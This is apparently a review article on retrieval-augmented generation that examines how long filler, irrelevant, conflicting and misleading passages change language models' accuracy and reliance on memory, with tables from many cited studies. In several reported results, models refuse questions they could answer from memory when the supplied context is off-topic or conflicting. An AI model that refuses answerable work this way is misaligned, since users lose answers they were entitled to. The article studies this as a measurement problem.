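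They started with four kinds of short problems: adding up three of 50 listed variables, school mathematics from the GSM8K dataset, multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and short programs from HumanEval. They split each problem into evidence and a question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. The filler came from essays by the investor Paul Graham.

A model might fail such a test because it can't find the evidence. To check this, Du and colleagues asked the models, in separate runs, to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. On the variable sums, recitation did fall by 17 points at the same length, but accuracy fell by 85 points.

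Essays could still distract a model that had found the evidence, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace. In another version, they put the whitespace first, so that the evidence stayed next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler, which excluded it from attention, the operation a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens. The model then worked from the same text as in the short version, but the question was still thousands of positions away from the evidence.

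The table shows how many percentage points Llama 3.1 8B lost with 30,000 tokens of each filler.

| Filler | Variable sums | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays after the evidence | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| Whitespace after the evidence | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Whitespace before the evidence | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Masked filler after the evidence | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 50.0 |

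Masking rules out distraction by the filler's content, since the model could not use any of it. Distance accounts for part of the remaining loss. The loss from whitespace on the variable sums shrank from 48 to 20 points when the evidence was next to the question, but the loss on MMLU hardly changed. Du and colleagues link the losses to earlier work suggesting that training leaves models biased towards some positions in the prompt.

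In one example of this failure, the problem gave *x*₁ = 100, *x*₂ = *x*₁ and *x*₃ = *x*₂ + 46, and asked for *x*₃. After 25,000 spaces, the model restated all the conditions correctly and worked out that *x*₂ was 100, but then concluded that it couldn't determine *x*₃ because it didn't have the value of *x*₂.

The paper reports drops of 13.9% to 85% across five models. Both figures are percentage points lost by the two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with essays as filler. Du and colleagues tested the other three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0, only with whitespace, and did not test their recitation because these models sometimes refused to recite. The three were mostly more robust. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points, and Gemini improved on GSM8K at every length. Claude lost 67.6 points on MMLU, a far larger drop than in its other results. Claude's figures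 for variable sums match its figures for HumanEval at every length, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

The number of passages determines how much of this applies to ordinary retrieval. Ten passages of 100 words come to fewer than 2,000 tokens, while the shortest filler in these tests was 3,750 tokens. At that length, whitespace lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 11.5 points on MMLU but only 0.4 on GSM8K. Many MMLU questions require knowledge that isn't in the prompt, so blank space alone can apparently make a model fail questions it could otherwise answer from memory, which matters for comparisons with a closed-book test.

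Shortening the prompt restored much of the lost accuracy. Mistral 7B scored 35.5% on GSM8K when the prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays. It scored 66.7% when it first copied out the relevant text and then answered from a new prompt containing only that text.

Long inputs can also exceed the software's length limit. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) tested FLAN-T5-base, a small older model. Going from three passages to five raised the retrieval hit rate from 77.8% to 83.4% but lowered exact match from 48.1% to 36.7%. The average input grew from 341 to 470 tokens, and the software truncated inputs at 512. Since the question came after the passages, truncation at the end could have removed part of it. Muthyam lists truncation and the difficulty of using a crowded prompt as possible causes of the drop in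 exact match.

### Refusal or a return to memory

A model that learned the answer in training can still give it when the passages don't contain it. In Fasolino's experiment, however, Llama 3.1 8B was prompted to answer "based ONLY on the provided context", and it refused in all 147 runs with off-topic passages.

Refusals also explain why accuracy fell from 83.7% closed-book to 77.6% with clean retrieval. The model never refused in the closed-book runs, but it refused in 12.2% of the runs with retrieval. Its share of wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 10.2%, so the retrieved passages prevented some errors, but the added refusals outnumbered them. The model refused eight questions that it had answered correctly closed-book, and Fasolino traces these refusals to cases where retrieval had missed the evidence.

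Only the closed-book prompt allowed the model to use its memory, so the six-point difference combines the effect of the passages with the effect of the instruction. Fasolino concludes that context "replaces" memory rather than competing with it, but the experiment shows this only for a model told to use the context instead of its memory.

Larger models with a more permissive prompt behaved quite differently. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5, on 1,000 questions generated from recent Wikipedia articles. Each model received the top five documents from a search, with a note that these "may or may not help", and was allowed to reply "I don't know". The closed-book prompt used nearly the same wording without the references to documents, so the two conditions were better matched than Fasolino's.

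For each model, Do and colleagues split the questions by whether the model had answered them correctly closed-book, and by whether the five retrieved documents included all the gold ones (a hit) or not (a miss). The table gives accuracy with retrieval, in percent, for five of the models, excluding questions with a deliberately false premise.

| Model | Known closed-book, hit | Known closed-book, miss | Not known closed-book, miss |
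|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.7 | 90.0 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 96.9 | 87.9 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.3 | 82.1 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.4 | 68.9 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.7 | 68.2 | 41.9 |

When retrieval failed, the models returned to memory less often than the middle column suggests. In the last column, the models had given no correct answer closed-book and retrieval had supposedly failed, yet they were right about half the time. Do and colleagues suggest that other documents also contained the answer, or gave enough hints for the model to work it out. The models may have read some of the answers in the middle column from the documents too.

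A rough correction is possible. Suppose that the documents supply the answer for a share *h* of the misses, whether or not the model already knows it, and that the model answers from memory in a share *r* of the remaining cases. Its accuracy on known questions after a miss is then

accuracy = *h* + (1 − *h*)*r*

For GPT-5, if *h* is 53.7%, *r* is about 74%, rather than the 87.9% in the table. For GPT-4.1, *r* is about 34%. These estimates assume that the documents are equally helpful for known and unknown questions, which may not be true. Still, they suggest that GPT-5 often went back to answering from memory and that GPT-4.1 may have done so only in a minority of cases.

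The models also refused more often after a miss. GPT-5's refusal rate rose from 1.8% to 26.5%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 10% to 52%. Do and colleagues state that the fall in accuracy was not due to more invented answers. That fits the results for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini, whose share of wrong answers fell slightly. The share rose for the other six models, by as much as 10.9 points for Llama 4 Scout, although the questions with misses may also have been harder.

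The difference in instructions is the most likely reason Fasolino's model always refused and these models did not. Fasolino's prompt made refusing the correct response to off-topic passages, even for a model that knew the answer, while the *IRB* prompt allowed answering from memory. Simply offering the option to refuse may also affect how a model responds. In tests by Mazuryk and colleagues, Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the gold passage and no option to refuse, but 80.2% with the prompt that allowed "Unsure about answer". The two prompts differed in other wording too, so the option may not explain the whole gap.

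Instructions can't be the only factor, because all eight models in *IRB* received the same ones. After a retrieval miss on a known question, the four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, scored 82% to 90%, while the other four scored 68% to 78%.

Training can also make a small model answer from memory more often. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Fasolino used, on prompts built from 800 questions in Natural Questions and containing hard distracting passages. They then tested it on a different dataset, TriviaQA. When none of the passages was relevant, its accuracy rose from 39.8% to 68.9%. Training on 800 questions from another dataset could hardly have taught the model the missing facts, so it probably already had many of the answers in memory but failed to give them when the prompt was full of irrelevant text.

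The passages also differed. Fasolino's were plainly off topic, which makes refusal easy, whereas those in *IRB* were the top search results and sometimes contained the answer. The number of passages also matters. When Do and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini more documents, both models refused less often and gave more right and more wrong answers.

A direct test would give Llama 3.1 8B and a frontier model the same off-topic passages under both instructions. Neither study did this, and GPT-5, the newest model in either, already has several successors.

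## How conflicting and misleading passages change answers

A conflicting passage, unlike an irrelevant one, supplies its own answer. If the model repeats that answer, an evaluator can usually tell that it came from the passage. Researchers have therefore run many such tests, but the results differ widely. In some tests, models keep their remembered answers despite the contradiction, while in others they accept nearly every false statement. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers made the conflicts.

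### Kinds of conflict

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds of conflict: between a passage and the model's memory, among passages, and within the memory itself, where the model answers a question differently when someone rewords it. Conflicts among passages are common. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that 57% of web queries return paragraphs that contradict each other.

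Passages can be wrong or misleading in several ways. A false passage states something that was never true, whereas an outdated one was true when written. A partisan passage may contain only true statements but frame them so that readers draw the wrong conclusion. A passage can also be a joke or satire. In May 2024, Google's AI search told users to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day, advice that Pham Van and Tran trace to a forum joke and a satirical article.

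Outdated passages also create a problem for evaluators. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* hypothesizes that changing or disputed facts leave conflicting answers in a model's memory. If a model has learned the names of both the old and the new prime minister, a passage naming either one may only change which remembered name it gives. An evaluator who sees the answer change could wrongly conclude that the model got the name from the passage.

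### From swapped names to real documents

Longpre and colleagues call their answer-swapping method entity substitution. Because the rest of the passage stays the same, it often still points to the original answer. In one altered passage, the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. Models are less likely to use a substitute that fits badly. When the researchers replaced a number with text, the model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time.

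In 2022, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* applied the method to systems that read up to 100 passages. When the substitute replaced the original answer in all 100, one system gave the original answer to only 2.4% of questions, compared with 17% in the earlier single-passage test on a version of the same dataset. When the substitute appeared in a random half of the passages that had contained the original answer, the system gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. The paper concludes that models use memory to break ties between passages, but the leftover clues also favour the original answer, even in the altered passages. The preference for the original answer weakened when the alternative was more realistic, such as an answer from an outdated text collection.

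Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, avoided leftover clues by having ChatGPT write the conflicting passages from scratch. They prepared each question in four steps:

1. The model answers closed-book and writes a background passage that supports its answer.
2. Software picks a different answer, and ChatGPT writes a passage supporting that one.
3. Another model checks that each passage really supports its answer.
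4. The tested model answers again with its own background passage in the prompt. If its answer changes, the researchers drop the question, because the memory was not firm.

The model then chose between the remembered answer, the new answer and "uncertain". When eight models received two passages for the new answer and none for their own, the memorization ratio was only 1.7% to 15.8% on questions about people, places and works. With one passage for each answer, it rose to between 43% and 65%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with what one already believes. But a model with no preference would score 50%, and two of the eight scored less. The evidence for a bias is stronger with two passages for each answer, where all eight scored between 54% and 76%. The order of the passages also affected the ratio, which for Llama 2 7B was 33% when the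 passage supporting its own answer came first and 83% when the opposing one did.

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) kept only questions that a model had answered wrongly closed-book, then supplied a real document with the right answer. In one case, the model had answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but according to the document, it was cholera. Across six datasets, the three main models kept their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. However, they didn't always switch to the right answer. Llama 2 7B did so in 77% of cases on average, and switched to a different wrong answer in 21%.

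Models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if the document mentioned it. For example, when asked about the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, a model answered Beyoncé, but the document named Coldplay as the main act and Beyoncé as a guest. Kortukov and colleagues tested this effect by adding the model's old answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, this raised the share of cases in which Llama 2 7B kept its old answer from 1.4% to 12.5%. An evaluator can't attribute such an answer to memory alone, because the prompt also contains it.

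### Confidence and plausibility

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) studied what makes a model choose one source over the other. The researchers wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with one document that contained the answer. They then edited the answers in the documents, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and changing names in ways that ranged from slight to comical.

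When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer in 60.8% of cases and its own in 32.7%. Claude Opus gave the document's answer in 31.3% and its own in 58.5%. When only the document was right, both models followed it about 90% of the time, so Claude's resistance to wrong documents didn't make it reject correct ones.

Models followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the closed-book answer and fitted a straight line for each model and subject. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. With a slope of −0.45, an increase in confidence from 50% to 60% reduces the share of answers that follow the document by 4.5 percentage points.

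Models also followed the document less often when the edit was larger. In one question, the correct maximum dose of olanzapine was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It followed a document that gave 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 3 or 300 mg. This is only a tendency, since GPT-4o also did not follow a document that gave 12 mg, which is closer to its own answer than 45 mg is.

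A model can reject a document's answer and still use the document. Without the document, GPT-4o answered that Ivan Rybovalov was born in Kharkiv. When the document gave his birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", a comical replacement for Simferopol, the model correctly answered Simferopol. It had probably worked out the original name from the fake one or from the surrounding text. *ClashEval* counts this as the model not preferring the context, although the document very probably changed the answer.

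### Partisan passages

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGuard, a test of political fact-checking that uses naturally misleading text instead of planted errors. The researchers collected 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated, and 16,331 related documents from Reddit. GPT-4 then judged each claim true or false with one document in the prompt. They labelled the document "supporting" if GPT-4 was right, "misleading" if it was wrong, and "unrelated" if it found the document irrelevant.

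The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the eight models. In the last column, the researchers skipped the search and gave the models documents labeled "misleading". They call this an oracle condition, but unlike the usual one, it contains no gold passages.

| Model | No documents | Top search result | Misleading oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 38.3 |
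| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 46.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 26.9 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 36.8 |

All eight models scored below 50% in the last condition, worse than guessing. Part of this drop comes from how the documents were labeled. A document counts as "misleading" whenever GPT-4 answers wrongly with it, even if GPT-4 would have been wrong without it. Only 788 claims have such a document, and they may be harder than the rest, so closed-book accuracy on those claims would be a fairer baseline. Zeng and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly assigned the same labels as GPT-4, so the labels don't merely reflect one model's quirks. However, this agreement doesn't show how many of the claims the models would have got wrong without the documents.

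Ordinary search did much less damage. The eight models lost 0.9 to 4.8 points with the top result in the prompt, although that result was misleading for 21.3% of claims. The collection also had no reference works to balance the Reddit posts.

Some of the misleading documents did not contradict the claim. In one case, the claim was about 2010 and the document was about the start of the COVID pandemic, and the model treated the difference as a contradiction. Another document only expressed an opinion, which the model took as fact.

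### Asking the model for both answers

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, use "context compliance" for cases where the context determines the answer even though it conflicts with the model's memory. To expose these cases, they designed a prompt called Context-Driven Decomposition (CDD). The prompt asks the model to state the answer the context implies, then its own answer, and compare the two. If they differ, the model identifies the statement responsible and judges whether that statement contradicts established facts. It then gives a final answer.

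They tested the prompt on 2,250 questions, each with its original passages and with a version that Gemini 2.5 Flash had altered. The alterations swapped names, shifted dates, introduced contradictions or added distracting evidence. The same model then answered the questions, with these accuracies in percent:

| Prompt | Original passages | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.9 | 63.0 |
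| CDD | 67.2 | 78.1 |

CDD raised accuracy with altered passages but lowered it by almost 18 points with good ones. A single instruction to prioritize well-established facts over the context raised accuracy on the altered passages to 73.5%, so most of the gain did not require CDD's five steps.

The 78.1% also doesn't measure how often the model answered from memory. Its closed-book accuracy on these questions was 44.7%, so even with the standard prompt the altered passages helped more than they hurt. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of the passages still contained other evidence for the right answer, and that the scoring may have accepted some hedged answers.

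A harsher test used 500 questions about popular misconceptions, with the misconception as the only context. Accuracy was 15.0% with the standard prompt and 62.0% with CDD. There was no closed-book run, so it is unclear how many answers the misconceptions changed from right to wrong. The standard prompt also told the model to answer "based on the context", so for many of its errors the model was following instructions.

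To check whether the written steps affected the final answer, the researchers inserted the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the model's reasoning. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, but this result is ambiguous because the inserted sentence is partly an instruction. Accuracy hardly changed for three Claude models, although CDD had improved it by 2.2 to 4.6 points, so the written comparison may not show how Claude chose its answer. The model's "own answer" in the second step doesn't measure memory alone, because the model has already seen the context and may be influenced by it.

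### The three-regime account

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed because they tested three different situations. In the first, the model sees a single contradicting document, and its quality matters most. In the second, the model's own answer is also in the prompt, and the strength of the model's memory matters most. In the third, an instruction says which source to use, and that instruction outweighs everything else.

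He tested five models on 450 questions about people and creative works, each with a one-sentence false statement. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer, in percent. The last column covers 100 of the questions.

| Model | Statement alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
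| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

On the same 100 questions, all five models adopted the false answer essentially every time when the prompt told them to use only the document. So the 99.1% for Claude describes its default behavior and does not mean it cannot resist a false statement.

The second regime has weaker support. In that condition, the model first answered the question, and the next message began "New source disagrees" before giving the false statement. Either the earlier answer or this warning could have made models more resistant. Memory strength seemed to matter, since Claude adopted 95.3% of the false answers about obscure subjects and 71.7% of those about famous ones. Jeripity Venkata did not vary the quality of the documents, so the claim about the first regime depends on comparing older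 studies.

In one of those comparisons, the paper wrongly says that the models of Longpre and colleagues ignored the document about 47% of the time. According to *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, those models gave the original answer 17% of the time on Natural Questions and the substitute answer 47% of the time. The other 36% of answers matched neither, so much of what looks like reliance on memory may have been poor reading.

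### From conflict tests to ordinary use

The choice of questions can bias a conflict test in either direction. Keeping only questions that the model answers correctly selects for strong memories, which makes the model seem less reliant on context than it usually is. In the many-passage study, this filter removed 70% to 80% of the Natural Questions examples. Kortukov and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered incorrectly, and many of those answers were probably guesses that a model would easily give up. Jeripity Venkata compared the two groups, using a prompt that reminded the model of its earlier answer. Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false statement for 83.0% of the questions it got wrong closed-book and 56.6% of those it got right. The other four models showed much smaller differences.

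Planted contradictions are also cleaner than most real ones. A single confident sentence with nothing around it is easy for a model to follow, so tests that use one can overstate how much the model relies on ordinary passages. Tests that crudely substitute a new answer into a passage can understate that reliance if the surrounding text gives the original answer away.

Most of these tests supply one passage, but real systems usually supply several. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the edited one, the share of cases in which GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with the false one fell from 58.2% to 38.3%. Some of the added documents may have contained the right answer, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the model relied more on memory. When Claude Opus's own answer was wrong and the document was right, the model followed the document 90.1% of the time with one document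 but 77.8% with five.

Conflict tests also contain far more errors than most retrieval systems encounter, and Wu and colleagues warn that their rates do not describe ordinary use. Pham Van and Tran give a formula that corrects for this. If π is the share of contexts that are right, a method's overall score is

*S*(π) = π*S*(1) + (1 − π)*S*(0)

*S*(1) is a method's score when the context is right, and *S*(0) is its score when the context is wrong. A conflict test measures only *S*(0). Applying the formula to the CDD results shows that the standard prompt is better than CDD unless more than 54% of contexts are altered. If 10% are altered, the standard prompt scores 82.7% and CDD scores 68.3%. This assumes that real errors resemble the planted ones and affect similar questions.

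### Why evaluators still need conflicts

Despite these problems, there is a strong argument for conflict tests. We can tell from the answer alone which source the model used only when memory and the passage disagree, as with Kaepernick's team. Kortukov and colleagues create such disagreements with real, unedited documents, though only for questions the model gets wrong.

However, a conflict between a passage and the model's memory shows which source the model follows when they disagree. The model may use the other source when they agree, as in the earlier example of Germany's capital.

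Models also decline to answer in many cases where the supplied context conflicts with what they know. Pham Van and Tran kept each question the same and changed only the accompanying database facts. In 267 cases, Llama 3.1 8B knew the answer but received facts that pointed to a wrong one. It answered correctly in 12.0% of these cases, answered wrongly in 19.9%, and declined to answer in the remaining 68%.

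## Why an accuracy gain cannot be credited to one source

Retrieval changes several things in a prompt at once, so the accuracy gain doesn't show how much of the change came from evidence, how much came from noise, or which answers the model could have given from memory. Evaluators often call this confounding, but the word covers three different problems that need different remedies.

### What makes something a confounder

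Retrieval noise is a confounder in the loose, traditional sense because it varies with retrieval and also affects the answers. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain that this definition is too broad, because adjusting for some variables that meet it adds bias. Their own definition is based on the outcome each case would have under each condition.

For a question in a retrieval test, let *Y*₁ be its score with passages and *Y*₀ its score without them. Let *A* be the condition that the question actually gets, 1 or 0. There is no confounding if

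*Y*ₐ ⊥ *A*, for *a* = 0 and *a* = 1

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", so the questions that get passages must be neither easier nor harder, on the whole, than the questions that don't. If this requirement fails across all questions, it may still hold among questions that match on a set of other variables, such as topic and difficulty. A confounder is a variable in such a set, provided that no smaller part of the set would be enough to meet the requirement. It must also come before the exposure (the condition under test), or at least not result from it.

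By this definition, a plain accuracy gain has no confounder, because the evaluator asks every question in both conditions. Medical researchers call this a crossover design. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests crossover trials for pain research, in which each patient serves as their own control, with a pause between treatments so that the first can wear off. A language model needs no pause, because nothing carries over from one fresh prompt to the next.

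The gain is therefore a fair estimate of how turning on retrieval affects accuracy. But crediting the gain to the evidence alone causes problems, as does comparing questions where retrieval succeeded with questions where it failed.

### Popular facts as a common cause

*Assessing risk of bias*, a proposed framework for judging medical studies, uses "confounder" to mean a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. A subject's popularity can be a confounder when an evaluator compares retrieval hits with misses to measure the effect of evidence. Models recall facts about famous subjects better because training text mentions those subjects more often. A search may also find such facts more easily because more passages repeat them. Accuracy would then be higher on hits even if the passages had no effect on the model's answers.

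The figures in *When Not to Trust Language Models* fit this account. They imply that the retriever found the answer for 63% of the questions GPT-3 answered correctly closed-book, but for only 31% of the others. The retriever had no access to GPT-3's memory, so the difference must come from the questions themselves. Popularity is one likely reason, since its correlation with GPT-3's closed-book accuracy was roughly 0.4. Question type may be another, since a country's name, for example, is easy to guess and also appears in many passages.

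Sanchit Pandey's 200-question pilot in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* shows how misleading the comparison can be. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy (%), split by whether the retrieved passages contained the answer string.

| Prompt | Answer in the passages | Answer not in the passages |
|---|---|---|
| With passages | 27.1 | 3.8 |
| Closed-book | 37.1 | 10.0 |

Without passages, the model's accuracy was already 27.1 points higher on hits (questions for which retrieval found a passage containing the answer) than on misses. With passages, the gap was 23.3 points, but this doesn't measure a benefit from evidence, since adding the passages lowered accuracy on the hits by 10 points. The comparison between hits and misses is confounded in the strict sense, and comparing each question's results with and without passages removes the confounding.

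### Retrieval as a bundled treatment

Turning on retrieval adds evidence, noise and length to the prompt, and often a new instruction. These are all parts of the treatment, so they don't confound its overall effect. The accuracy gain correctly measures their joint effect but doesn't show how much each one contributed.

The bundle also varies from one test to another. Statisticians require a treatment to have one well-defined meaning. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* warns that otherwise a study compares different treatments under the same label. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* calls these unrecognised differences "versions of treatment" and notes that they may affect the same individual differently. In the trivia test by Dong and colleagues, for example, "with retrieval" covered two sets of passages that gave very different gains.

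Noise is a confounder in the strict sense if the exposure is the evidence alone, because the decision to retrieve brings in both the evidence and the noise, and the noise also affects the answer. To adjust for it, an evaluator would have to test the model on the same question with only the noise or only the evidence. A comparison that only switches retrieval on and off includes neither condition.

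### Wrong labels as a mismeasured exposure

Relevance labels can be wrong about which prompts contained the evidence. These errors don't change the accuracy gain, which is calculated without the labels, but they do affect any comparison between hits and misses and any oracle condition built from the labels.

If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, they usually make an effect look smaller, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, written for its own risk assessments. Suppose a model is right on 80% of 500 true hits and 40% of 500 true misses. If a random fifth of the labels in each group are wrong, labelled hits score 72% and labelled misses score 48%. The difference shrinks from 40 points to 24.

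Labeling errors that depend on the outcome can exaggerate an effect. The labels in RAGuard, a test of political claims, could do this because they depended on GPT-4's answers. Wrong labels are a measurement error rather than confounding, and adjusting for popularity would not correct them. They also distort estimates of the model's memory that depend on knowing what was in the prompt.

### Newly correct minus newly wrong

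Even without labels, an evaluator can learn more from the two runs than the gain shows. Each of *N* questions falls into one of four groups. Let *B* be the number that the model gets right both times, *G* the number that it gets right only with retrieval, *L* the number that it gets right only closed-book, and *W* the number that it gets wrong both times. Then

closed-book accuracy = (*B* + *L*) / *N*

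accuracy with retrieval = (*B* + *G*) / *N*

accuracy gain = (*G* − *L*) / *N*

The gain is the share of newly correct answers minus the share of newly wrong ones. Here are two invented systems that each go from 500 to 650 correct answers out of 1,000:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 500 | 380 |
| Newly correct | 150 | 270 |
| Newly wrong | 0 | 120 |
| Wrong both times | 350 | 230 |
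| Accuracy gain | +15 points | +15 points |
| Distraction loss | 0% | 24% |

System A loses no correct answers, so only better passages or better reading can improve it. System B would reach 77% if it kept the 120 answers it lost. An evaluator can't tell from the two accuracy scores which system they have. Both systems give 350 wrong answers with retrieval, and every lost answer must be among them, so the scores are compatible with any number of losses from 0 to 350.

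The four groups still don't identify the source of an answer. A newly correct answer may come from evidence or from an instruction that makes the output easier to score. The source is also unclear when an answer is right both times. Chen and colleagues describe a question about a common misconception, where the passage supports "yes" but the correct answer is "no". A model that answers "no" may have detected the conflict, ignored the passage or recalled the fact.

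Retrieval can also change a model's answer without changing its accuracy. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes some cases in which the passages changed the model's answer from one wrong answer to another.

### Four-way results from real models

In *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models*, Kim and Ye (2026) sorted answers to 1,000 Natural Questions items in this way. They tested LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, which fill in masked positions over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Each prompt contained either three retrieved documents or the words "No relevant context available", which kept the instructions the same in both conditions. The table adds the earlier GPT-3 results on obscure and popular subjects. The first five columns of figures are shares of all questions, in percent or percentage points, and the last is the distraction loss.

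| Model | Right both times | Newly correct | Newly wrong | Wrong both times | Gain | Distraction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 24 | 17 | 10 | 49 | +7 | 29% |
| LLaDA 8B | 4.0 | 13.5 | 5.1 | 77.4 | +8.4 | 56% |
| Dream 7B | 10.0 | 25.9 | 4.9 | 59.2 | +21.0 | 33% |

GPT-3 and LLaDA had similar accuracy gains, but LLaDA lost more than half of its correct closed-book answers, while GPT-3 lost less than a third. LLaDA and Dream lost correct answers on almost the same share of all questions, but LLaDA lost a larger proportion of its correct closed-book answers because it had fewer to begin with.

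Kim and Ye then changed how the models combine the two sources. At each step, their software computes the model's predictions with and without the documents. It follows the documents more closely when they change the predictions a lot and leave little uncertainty. With this method, LLaDA's newly correct answers rose from 13.5% to 23.4% and its newly wrong ones fell from 5.1% to 2.2%. The gain rose from 8.4 to 21.2 points with the same questions, documents and model weights.

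### A study of small models

In the main experiment, Pandey split the accuracy gain by whether each model already knew the answer, using 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA. Four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters first answered the questions closed-book. A question counted as "known" to a model if the model's answer was an exact match, and as "unknown" otherwise.

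The models then answered with passages from a vector search, and again in an oracle condition, where a passage containing the answer string came first. The main results cover the 756 questions for which the collection contained such a passage. The table shows accuracy in percent for the three Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Share known | Unknown, search | Unknown, oracle | Known, search | Known, oracle |
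|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 9.0 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| 3B | 13.6 | 6.2 | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| 7B | 18.5 | 8.0 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

The smallest model, SmolLM2-360M, got nothing right with passages, but it had only 11 known questions to lose.

The net effect weights the gain on unknown questions and the loss on known ones by the size of each group. For the 7B model with search results, this gives

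(0.815 × 8.0) − (0.185 × 51.2) = 6.5 − 9.5 ≈ −3.0 points

The 1.5B model lost 1.6 points and the 3B model lost 1.9. With oracle passages, the 7B model gained 4.2 points, and the same calculation gives gains of 4.0 points for the 1.5B model and 4.9 for the 3B model.

Pandey concludes that small models fail mostly because they can't use passages, since the 7B model missed 85% of the unknown questions even in the oracle condition. Pandey also concludes that adding context makes models below 7B lose known answers, whatever the quality of the context.

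The first conclusion assumes that the oracle passages contained usable evidence. Pandey chose them by searching for the answer string in a sample of about 2% of Wikipedia. For most questions, the sample probably didn't include the article with the evidence, so many of the passages may mention the right name only in connection with something else. In one oracle test, Qwen2.5-3B replied that it couldn't determine from the context who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. Pandey counts this as a failure because the passage contained the answer, Andrew Lloyd Webber, but the reply was correct if the passage didn't connect him with the musical.

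Pandey acknowledges that some oracle passages may mention the answer only incidentally. Dropping the 15% with the lowest scores changed accuracy by at most a point, but with a sample this small, far more than 15% of the questions could lack real evidence.

The claim that retrieval quality doesn't matter depends on significance tests. On known questions, oracle passages beat search results by 7.0 points for the 1.5B model, 8.0 for the 3B model and 9.6 for the 7B model. Only the last difference was statistically significant. The smaller models had fewer known questions, which makes a difference of the same size harder to detect. The results are consistent with retrieval quality having a similar effect on all three models.

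Passage quality clearly matters in a much larger model. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) reports results for Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions that were easy for the model without passages. The instruct version answered 90.4% correctly with a relevant passage, 8.5% with a distracting one and 1.7% with a random one. Most of the lost accuracy came from refusals, which reached 97.6% with random passages. The base version still answered 89.4% correctly with random passages, so irrelevant text alone did it little harm.

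Pandey also checked whether the losses occurred because the standard prompt told the model to answer from the context. A second version of the prompt allowed the model to use its own knowledge. In the pilot, this version raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by only half a point, which left it 7 points below the closed-book score. This result is better evidence against the idea that the instruction overrides memory than for it, because if the instruction did, permission to use memory should have restored much of the lost accuracy. Pandey, however, treats the result as partial support for the idea.

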